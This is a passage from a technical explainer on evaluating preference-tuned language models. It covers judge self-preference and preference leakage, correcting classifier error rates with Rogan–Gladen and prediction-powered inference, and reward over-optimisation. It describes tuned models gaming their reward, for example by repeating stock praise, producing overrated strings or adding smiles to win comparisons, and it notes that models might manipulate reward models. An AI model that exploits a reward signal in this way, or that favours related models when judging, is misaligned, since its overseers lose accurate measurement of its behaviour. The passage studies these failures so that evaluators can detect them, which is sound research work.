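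Developers now often use language models to judge outputs, and also use them to produce training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge is related to the model that produced the data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

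Their leakage score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the other student's teacher is. For one student it is

(w_own − w_avg)/w_avg,

where w_own is the win rate under its own teacher and w_avg is the mean of its win rates under the two judges. The researchers average this over both students. If each teacher prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, each student's mean win rate is 50% and the score is 20%.

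For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended strongly on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data.

| Judge's relation to the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

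The effect was not universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was close to zero, even though each judged its own student.

All of these students learned by imitating their teachers' answers. In a version closer to preference tuning, the teachers only chose between pairs of responses, the students learned from those choices through DPO, and the leakage score was 5.2%. This is encouraging, but the score doesn't measure mistakes the two judges share. If GPT-4o and Gemini both overrate long answers, both students learn to write long answers, both judges rate them highly, and the leakage score stays at zero.

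Li and colleagues avoided that limitation in a smaller test against human labels. They collected pairs of responses in which one came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs and people had already chosen the better response. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's response more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Prompting did not reduce the gap, but adjusting the scores with a held-out set cut it to 7.3 points.

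Hiding the models' names is unlikely to solve the problem. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The answers did carry a recognisable style, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a different style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, for medical answers, revealing which model wrote an answer reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%.

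Part of a judge's apparent favouritism may be deserved, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, because its relatives may simply write better answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) deals with this by calculating how much more often a judge prefers a related model than people do, then subtracting the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model. Other measurements are less uniform:

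- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the bias as a ratio, with values above 1 for judges that give their relatives too much credit. GPT-5 reached 11.9 on programming tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.72 on health questions, which means it was harder on its relatives.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge with judges from other families. Gemma and Llama judges raised their relatives' win rates by 3.8% and 2.6%, and a Qwen judge lowered its relatives' by 2.8%.

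The size and direction of the bias are unpredictable, so correcting for it requires new measurements each time. *CoEval* (2026) takes a simpler approach and excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test. For a preference-tuned model, the evaluator should also exclude judges from the company whose model supplied the preferences. Otherwise, a GPT model could judge a Qwen model tuned on GPT-4o's choices.

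### Is full independence possible?

All sentiment classifiers learn roughly the same concept, and many learn it from the same public reviews. Sharing a concept doesn't prevent two classifiers from being independent, and the check requires it, because a classifier with a different concept would measure something else. The check also requires their errors to be unrelated.

Shared data is a more serious difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and also for more accurate models. An evaluator who switches to the most accurate classifier available may therefore make fewer errors overall but share more of the remaining ones. (The measure itself does not carry over to two-class sentiment, where two wrong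 classifiers always give the same answer. The table of joint errors above avoids this.)

Using different suppliers does not guarantee unrelated errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If three perfect forecasters all gave an event a 70% chance and it didn't happen, their errors would be identical even though none of them had made a mistake.

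Mistakes in the human labels can inflate the overlap between the sentiment classifiers' errors in the same way. If the person who labelled the 500 texts mistakenly marked a positive one as not positive, and both classifiers correctly called it positive, both would appear to be wrong. A second reader should therefore check the 30 texts on which both seemed to fail. If 10 of them turn out to be positive, the reward classifier has 40 real errors, the evaluation classifier shares 20 of them, and the overlap falls from 60% to 50%. The remaining 20 texts should be read closely to learn which kinds of output a third scorer would need to handle better.

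## How do the classifier's own mistakes change the result?

A classifier's mistakes can shrink, enlarge or reverse the measured shift, even when they are unrelated to the reward model's errors. An evaluator who has some human labels can correct for these mistakes by estimating two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive texts that the classifier labels positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other texts, including neutral ones, that it labels positive.

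### Where sentiment classifiers fail

Most sentiment classifiers learn from reviews and social-media posts, which usually express an opinion. Language models also write stories, explanations and dialogue. "She left the keys on the table and went upstairs" expresses no opinion, but a two-class classifier must label it positive or negative. The log-odds may be far from zero, because training on praise and complaints does not teach a classifier to score neutral text near zero.

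Neutral text is common even on social media. In *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023), a three-class classifier labelled 46% of 314,645 tweets neutral. A two-class classifier would have had to label each tweet in that 46% positive or negative.

The classifier also makes mistakes when the words in a sentence suggest one sentiment but the sentence expresses another. "Nobody could call this film dull" is praise, although "nobody" and "dull" are more common in complaints. Sarcasm is harder because the wording may be entirely favourable, as in "The perfect film for anyone who needs to catch up on sleep". Classifiers that process whole sentences handle many of these cases, but not all.

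People may also disagree on the right label for mixed opinions and fiction. "The acting is superb and the story is a mess" could be labelled positive or negative. So could a sad scene told warmly: "They sat round his bed all night, holding his hands and laughing at the old stories, until his breathing stopped." A reader who judges the events will label this negative, while one who judges the tone may label it positive. The labelling instructions have to specify whether to judge events or tone. Otherwise, some of the classifier's apparent errors will be disagreements about what the label should measure.

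### Accuracy on different kinds of text

Rafailov and colleagues took their known reward from SiEBERT, a classifier that Hartmann and colleagues made by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on 15 collections of reviews, tweets and other texts. Hugging Face's *SiEBERT* page compares its accuracy with that of a smaller classifier trained only on sentences from film reviews. These are some of the results:

| Test texts | Film-review classifier | SiEBERT |
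|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| IMDb film reviews | 80.6% | 96.0% |
| Product reviews | 84.7% | 98.0% |
| Titles of product reviews | 65.5% | 87.0% |
| Tweets | 70.1% | 88.5% |
| Average of all 15 collections | 78.1% | 93.2% |

The film-review classifier scores about 20 points lower on tweets than on the sentences it classifies best. Both classifiers do much worse on the titles of product reviews than on the reviews themselves, so they may also be unreliable in checks that score completions of only 15 or 24 tokens.

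SiEBERT had an advantage in this comparison because its training included other texts from the same 15 collections. When its developers left one collection out of training and tested on that one, accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, to roughly 90%. This drop is small, but every collection contained labelled opinions, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately SiEBERT would classify a continuation of a fantasy novel. The developers advise users to label some of their own texts by hand.

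The type of classifier also matters. Koonchanok and colleagues tested three tools on 1,000 tweets they had labelled themselves. For each tool, they calculated the percentage of positive, neutral and negative tweets it labelled correctly, then averaged the three percentages. VADER, a word list with rules for negation and emphasis, scored 51%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two fine-tuned classifiers scored 66% and 68%. The better one still overstated the share of positive tweets and understated the share of negative ones, so its mistakes did not cancel out.

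*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned classifiers with prompted language models. On three collections of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B was right 90–95% of the time, while the fine-tuned classifiers RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large were right 88–94% and 87–96% of the time. A Llama model with one billion parameters was right only about 70% of the time. With six emotions to choose from, the 8B model's best result was 56%, against 84% and 88% for the fine-tuned classifiers. The classifiers had been trained on examples of the same six labels, which probably explains much of the gap. For a choice between positive and negative, a medium-sized language model was about as good as a specialised classifier, and larger ones may be better.

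None of these accuracy figures is enough to correct a measured shift, because accuracy combines missed positive texts with false positives, and the two kinds of mistake affect the result in opposite directions.

### From the observed share to the true share

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are positive and q the share that the classifier calls positive. The classifier correctly recognises p·TPR of all the outputs as positive, and mistakenly adds (1 − p)·FPR, so

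q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR.

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives q − FPR = p·(TPR − FPR), and therefore

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to correct disease rates for the errors of a screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The algebra is the same for a sentiment classifier.

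In the running example, the observed shares were 52% for the reference model and 71% for the tuned model. Suppose that the classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15 on both models' outputs. The true shares are then

(0.52 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 49% and (0.71 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 75%.

The true shift is about 25 points, more than the raw shift of 19. The counts for the reference model confirm the calculation. About 197 of its 400 outputs are positive, and the classifier labels 178 of them correctly. It also mislabels 30 of the other 203 as positive, which gives the observed total of 208.

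When both models have the same error rates, the FPR cancels out of the difference:

true shift = raw shift/(TPR − FPR).

If the classifier has the same error rates on both models, its mistakes always make the raw shift too small, because the divisor is less than one for any imperfect classifier. They cannot reverse the shift's direction as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. Lee and colleagues show that a model's observed share is too high when its true share is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low when it is above. That point is 60% here, so the classifier overstates the reference model's 49% and understates the tuned model's 75%.

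Ignoring these errors also makes the usual confidence intervals misleading. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on 1,000 outputs, with 200 more labelled by people. For most true shares, the ordinary 95% interval around the observed share almost never contained the true value. An interval that allowed for uncertainty in both the outputs and the error rates contained it about 95% of the time.

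The formula can give a corrected share outside the range of 0 to 100%. The corrected share is negative if the observed share is below the estimated FPR, and it exceeds 100% if the observed share is above the estimated TPR. Such results can arise by chance in a small sample, but they may also mean that the estimated rates don't apply to the outputs being classified. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%.

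### When the error rates differ between the models

Tuning changes the texts the classifier scores, so it can change the error rates even though the classifier stays the same. In this table, the reference model's true share stays at 49% and the TPR stays at 0.90, while only the FPR on the tuned model's outputs varies.

| FPR on tuned outputs | True share for the tuned model | True shift |
|---|---|---|
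| 0.15 | 75% | +25 points |
| 0.30 | 68% | +19 points |
| 0.45 | 58% | +8 points |
| 0.53 | 49% | about 0 |
| 0.60 | 37% | −13 points |

At an FPR of 0.30, the raw shift of 19 points happens to be correct, because the extra false positives offset the usual understatement of the shift. At an FPR of about 0.53, tuning has not changed the true share of positive texts, and at higher FPRs it has reduced that share. Tuning can also change the TPR. If it makes positive texts more effusive, the classifier may miss fewer of them. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.15 on the tuned outputs, 70% of those outputs are actually positive and the true shift is about 21 points.

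An FPR can double without any exotic failure. Suppose the classifier calls 10% of negative texts and 35% of neutral ones positive, whichever model wrote them. If a fifth of the reference model's non-positive texts are neutral, its FPR is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.15.

If tuning replaces most complaints with neutral description, so that four fifths of the tuned model's non-positive texts are neutral, the same calculation gives a rate of 0.30. Tuning can also produce text that the classifier specifically overrates, which would raise the rate further.

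The evaluator therefore has to measure the error rates on each model's outputs separately. Measuring them once and using them for both models would halve the labelling, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. He had language models judge the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The judge Mistral Large was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a difference between TPR and FPR of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The estimates of Gemma's lead varied widely:

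| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with shared rates made a wrong result much worse, and the interval did not reflect the problem. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the estimate was too imprecise to use because dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every sampling error. No correction can make a classifier this poor reliable enough to compare two models.

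Sharing the rates because a test found no difference between them is risky, since small differences in error rates are hard to detect but can be enough to decide a close comparison. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference in judge quality included zero. Correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

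Sentiment checks have the same problem. If 75% of the tuned model's outputs are positive, a random sample of 200 contains only about 50 that are not. A false positive rate of 15% measured on 50 texts has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 25%. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, with their intervals and the number of labels, and weakening the claim when the rates are high or clearly different.

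### Combining many scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes better use of the labels. It estimates the classifier's average error directly, without separating it into a TPR and an FPR:

corrected share = average classifier label on many texts − average of (classifier label − human label) on the labelled texts.

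The method also works for a shift. Suppose the classifier finds a shift of 19 points on the 400 prompts, and a person labels both models' outputs for another 200 prompts. On those 200, the classifier finds a shift of 18 points and the person finds 23. The classifier understates the shift by 5 points there, so the corrected figure is 19 + 5 = 24 points. The evaluator can also use the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no labels, which requires no threshold.

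The squared standard error of one model's corrected share has two parts:

SE² = (variance of classifier labels)/N + (variance of classifier errors)/m,

where N is the number of texts with classifier labels only and m the number that a person has also labelled. More completions shrink the first part at little cost, and only more human labels shrink the second. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the errors in terms of the two rates:

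(1 − p)·FPR + p·(1 − TPR) − (p − q)².

For the tuned model in the running example, with an FPR of 0.15, the classifier's errors have a variance of 0.11, while the human labels have a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.19. Because the errors vary less, estimating their average takes fewer labels than estimating the share of positive texts from human labels alone.

A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), adjusts how much the estimate relies on the classifier:

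corrected share = human average on the labelled texts + λ × (classifier average on many texts − classifier average on the labelled texts).

With λ = 0 the classifier has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The program sets λ to minimize the variance, so a useless classifier gets a weight near zero. The resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than one from human labels alone or from ordinary PPI.

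The next table gives the standard error of the shift, in points, for the running example. The calculation uses the published variance formulas with a TPR of 0.90, an FPR of 0.15 and 200 labelled outputs from each model, and leaves out any gain from pairing the prompts.

| Method | 400 more outputs per model | Unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.2 | 4.3 |
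| PPI | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| PPI++ | 3.7 | 3.2 |

With 400 outputs, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than averaging the 200 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates and discards their information about the share of positive texts. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The raw shift has an unpaired standard error of 3.4 points, but it is also 6 points too low, and adding prompts cannot correct that bias.

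The check requires 400 human labels, which would take one person a little over three hours at 30 seconds per text. With unlimited outputs, PPI makes the estimate from 200 labels per model as precise as one from about 370 labels alone, and PPI++ raises that to about 440. For a check of this size, the classifier therefore roughly halves the number of texts people need to read.

Language-model judges face a similar limit. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited outputs. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner,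 Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in its experiments were smaller still. A sentiment classifier can avoid this limit, because recognising positive text may be easier for it than writing positive text is for the model. If the classifier in the running example were right on 97% of both positive and other texts, PPI with unlimited outputs would make each human label as useful as about seven without the classifier.

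With PPI, the evaluator must not use the labelled texts to train the classifier or adjust its threshold. Both mistakes are easy to make, and either would make the classifier look more accurate on those texts than it is elsewhere. If the evaluator avoids them, a poor classifier only makes the estimate less precise, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, and the interval remains valid.

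The labelled texts must also be a random sample of the outputs. If an evaluator labels extra non-positive texts to get a better estimate of the FPR, PPI can make the wrong correction. In the running example, the classifier overstates the share of positive texts by 2.5 points in a sample that is half positive, but understates it by 3.7 points among the tuned model's outputs, 75% of which are positive. With the half-positive sample, PPI would therefore subtract 2.5 points where it should add 3.7, and would put the tuned model at 68.5%.

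The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem because the TPR and FPR do not depend on how many positive and non-positive texts the sample contains. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its larger variance. It still assumes that the sample's positive texts are typical of the model's positive texts, and that its non-positive texts are typical of the model's non-positive texts. A sample with too many complaints and too few neutral passages would give the wrong FPR, as in the example where neutral text doubled the FPR.

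*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such differences by estimating a judge's error rates separately for different groups of outputs. For sentiment, the groups might be texts that express an opinion and texts that do not. This again requires more labels, because the 50 or so non-positive texts in a sample of 200 would have to be divided between the groups to estimate an FPR for each.

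## Can the score rise without the change people wanted?

The score can rise without the change people wanted, because tuning reinforces the reward classifier's mistakes as much as its correct judgements. Every reference model occasionally produces a text that the classifier scores too highly. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it makes that text more likely, just as it would a text that deserved the score.

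How much more likely depends on the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible tuned model, meaning the one with the highest reward after the penalty. It writes text y after prompt x with a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

where ρ(y|x) is the text's probability under the reference model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two texts were equally common before tuning and one has a reward 3 points higher, it becomes 20 times as common as the other with β = 1, and about 400 times as common with β = 0.5.

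Suppose, with invented figures, that a reference model writes three kinds of text. Truly positive texts make up 30% of its output and have log-odds of 3. Another 69% are not positive and have log-odds of −3. The last 1% are odd strings that are not positive either, but the classifier gives them log-odds of 6. The formula then gives these results:

| | Reference model | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
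| Truly positive | 30% | 71% | 60% | 7% |
| Not positive, low score | 69% | 22% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Not positive, overrated | 1% | 6% | 40% | 93% |
| Classifier calls positive | 31% | 78% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mean log-odds | −1.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

With the strongest penalty, most of the gain is real. As the penalty weakens, the overrated strings replace the good texts, but the mean score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, in which training continues to raise the reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. The classifier's false-positive rate rises from about 1% on the reference model's outputs to 23% with β = 3 and 99% with β = 1, although the classifier hasn't changed. A correction formula that used the rate from before tuning would not account for this increase.

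Training usually stops before a model reaches the best possible reward for its KL divergence. After two million continuations, Ziegler and colleagues' small models still scored well below that optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap. A KL penalty that is too weak for a long run can therefore seem adequate in a short one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate such failures to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the simplest case, the reward equals the true quality plus random noise, and picking high rewards partly means picking lucky errors. If both are normally distributed, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in reward multiplied by

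Var(quality)/[Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If the noise variance is a quarter of the quality variance, 80% of the gain is real. This kind of noise shrinks the improvement but cannot reverse it.

A reversal needs a further cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly unfamiliar text. Tuning moves the outputs away from the examples the reward model was trained on, and patterns that held in those examples may no longer hold. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length when extra words no longer help. With sentiment, a second phrase of praise may well indicate a happier reviewer, but a tenth probably doesn't. Gao and colleagues also discuss models that actively manipulate the reward model, but they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do so.

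### Film reviews with and without a penalty

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* compared the two situations directly in an experiment with film reviews. The researchers gave GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of a review and had it write 48 more. A classifier trained on labelled IMDb reviews both supplied the reward and scored the results. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 32 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely ones.

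Hired raters also scored 100 continuations from each model for sentiment and coherence. Three people rated each text, and higher ratings mean the text was more positive or more coherent.

| | Classifier score | Perplexity | Human sentiment rating | Human coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |

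Human raters found the model tuned without a penalty by far the most positive of the three, so sentiment did rise, and the model's high score did not come mainly from strings that only a classifier would rate as positive. They also rated it the least coherent, 0.44 below the untuned model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They rated the model tuned with the penalty 0.14 below the untuned model on coherence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

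Individual raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.12 and 0.20 for these models. The researchers calculated it separately for each model, which would lower it if texts from the same model differ little in quality, as they may. Averages of 300 ratings can still show differences between the models.

The raters also judged the original reviewers' endings, which were rated the most coherent texts in the study, at 4.13, and the least positive, at 3.01. A natural ending for a film review is often unfavourable or mixed, so a model that always praises the film will write some endings that don't fit their prompts.

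The sample texts show this happening. Given a prompt about a film in which a jealous, hard-drinking wife disappears, the model tuned without a penalty soon changed the subject to "A Very Merry Christmas", a family film with a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters. After a thoughtful prompt about Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*, it repeated "I highly recommend these movies!" between ratings out of five. The researchers concluded that it had learned stock phrases of praise and used them whatever the context.

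Counting two-word sequences reveals this habit. The number of different sequences, as a share of the total, was 29.4% in the untuned model's output, 27.8% after PPO with a penalty, and 19.7% after PPO without the penalty.

Perplexity would have been a less clear sign of the problem. In another set of PPO runs, the researchers gave early tokens as much credit for the final score as later ones. Perplexity rose to 41.0, almost as high as without the penalty, but this time the model did not become repetitive, and the share of different word pairs stayed at 29.5%. A modest rise in perplexity can also be harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on positive reviews raised it to 35.5, more than PPO with a penalty did, but people rated the two models' coherence about equally.

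All of these scores came from the classifier that had supplied the reward. The same paper includes a test that partly separates reward from scoring. The researchers trained reward classifiers on 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labelled reviews, then scored every tuned model with the 20,000-review classifier. PPO reached 0.598, 0.593 and 0.605 respectively. The spread between training runs was about 0.02, so these results are practically the same. Exploiting faults specific to the 2,000-review classifier would not have raised the score on the 20,000-review one, so at least the gain measured in this test carried over from one classifier to another.

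This is only partly reassuring, because the scoring classifier was trained on the same collection of reviews and probably shared many of the reward classifier's errors. Perplexity was somewhat higher with a tenth of the labels, 35.9 compared with 33.5, though it varied a lot between runs. The KL penalty seems to have been kept throughout the test. Without it, the models would have moved further from ordinary reviews, and the weaker classifier's faults would probably have mattered more.

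### Positive reviews and happy stories

A reward can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with fiction, for example, labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human choices to the model tuned on the Amazon review classifier for 77% of excerpts, and to the untuned model for 88%.

The classifier had learned to recognise approval. In a positive review, the writer says they like something, and often that others should buy it. A happy passage in a novel may contain no opinion. It can be happy because a character is relieved, two people are kind to each other or the narrator describes a place warmly. The labellers were told to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation and to consider the moods of all the characters, the narrator's mood and the mood implied by events.

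In one excerpt, three people approach a constable at a police station. The model tuned on human choices made him stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them". In one continuation from the model tuned on the classifier, a boy reported that a friend had been kidnapped. In another excerpt, where a character recalls a story about a local politician, the classifier-tuned model wrote, "I love that story. You should read it again." The line would be positive in a book review, but here it only makes the speaker sound odd. An evaluation classifier trained on other reviews might well have given it a high score too, since it would have learned the same idea of positivity.

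A model can also learn to win human comparisons without making the change people wanted. The published samples include three continuations from each model for the police-station excerpt and three for a scene in which a woman faces a man named Gunnar. Somebody smiles in all six continuations from the model tuned on human choices, in two from the model tuned on the classifier, and in none from the untuned model. Six texts per model are far too few to measure how often each one does this, but adding a smile is an easy way to make almost any scene look happier. Labellers who compare one pair of texts at a time may never notice how often it happens.

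More labels of the same kind made little difference. Labellers preferred a model tuned on 20,000 choices to the one tuned on 5,000 for only 52% of excerpts.

The labels were also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues report 38% agreement between researchers and labellers in their main text, but their appendix gives 44%, plus or minus 5 points, for that comparison and 38% for agreement between two labellers. Both figures are low, since guessing would give 25%.

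The agreement figures do not contradict the 88% preference for the tuned model. They come from choices among four continuations by the untuned model, many of which were probably about equally happy. Differences between a tuned and an untuned model are easier to see. A majority vote also removes some of the random disagreement, though not a preference that most labellers share, such as a liking for smiles.

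### When most of the remaining detections are wrong

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, studied toxicity, defined as language rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Their study shows how a classifier's errors change as developers try harder to lower its score, though they did not use preference tuning.

They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on web pages, and reduced its toxicity in three ways:

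- They retrained it on web pages from which they had removed documents with high toxicity scores. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents.
- They generated up to four continuations and returned the first one that a toxicity classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, they returned the one with the lowest toxicity score.
- They adjusted the model's internal activations during generation to steer it away from toxic text.

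The researchers scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used classifier for online comments. They trained a separate classifier to choose among the four continuations, to avoid using Perspective API for both selection and scoring. But they also used Perspective API to filter the training data, so the scorer was independent for only part of the study.

The automatic scores improved greatly. The researchers sampled 25 continuations for each harmless prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation scored as toxic. This share was 44% for the original model, 5% when the separate classifier chose among continuations, and 1% with all three methods combined.

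People then rated 300 texts from each version, with at least three raters per text. On average, they also found the modified models less toxic, and versions with lower automatic scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too, so the average improvement was real. But after strong intervention, most of the texts that Perspective API still rated above 0.75 for toxicity were harmless.

This can happen even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic and 900 harmless texts, and a classifier detects 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 toxic texts and 27 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the flagged texts are mistakes. If an intervention reduces the toxic texts to 10, the classifier flags 8 of them and about 30 harmless ones. Now nearly four fifths of the flagged texts are mistakes. Further attempts to reduce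 the number of flagged texts will mostly remove harmless ones.

In Welbl and colleagues' study, the harmless texts that the classifier flagged often mentioned particular groups of people. The model trained with the strictest filter produced some texts that scored above 0.5, and 30% of these contained the word "gay". That model also became worse at predicting text about women and ethnic minorities, more so than text about men and European Americans. Raters judged its continuations about as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant to the prompt as the original model's, so they would not have noticed this damage by reading individual texts.

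A classifier trained on reviews may underrate any text that mentions illness, war or death, including a warm memory of a grandmother's last summer. A model tuned on that classifier's score would then learn to avoid those subjects. To check for this, an evaluator can compare the topics of the outputs before and after tuning, and read the tuned model's lowest-scoring texts. If most of those texts are already cheerful, raising the score further would achieve little.

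### Reward against distance from the reference model

Gao and colleagues measured how the gap between the reward and true quality grows during optimisation. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised only the proxy's score.

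They used two methods. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the model, but it does change the distribution of the answers it returns, with a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For the best of 1,000 answers, that is about 5.9 nats.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be two constants fitted to the data. The change in gold reward, measured from the untuned model, followed these curves:

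best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 6 nats, which is equivalent to choosing the best of roughly 1,400 answers. By 25 nats the gain is gone. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and falls more slowly. The proxy reward doesn't peak in the experiments, and at larger distances it rises roughly in proportion to d.

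The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold reward.

Larger proxies and more preference data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

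The KL penalty helped surprisingly little. It kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from there, the gold reward was about the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping the training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. This suggests that in the film-review experiment, training the model without a penalty for fewer steps might have helped more than adding one.

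They also found that PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A limit of 6 nats that suits one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Leaving out the separate reward model, as DPO does, therefore does not prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not prevent it either. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, and may have made the problem worse.

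Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence. At first the gain rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues found. Once K exceeds about log M, the data set the limit, and moving further from the reference model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation.

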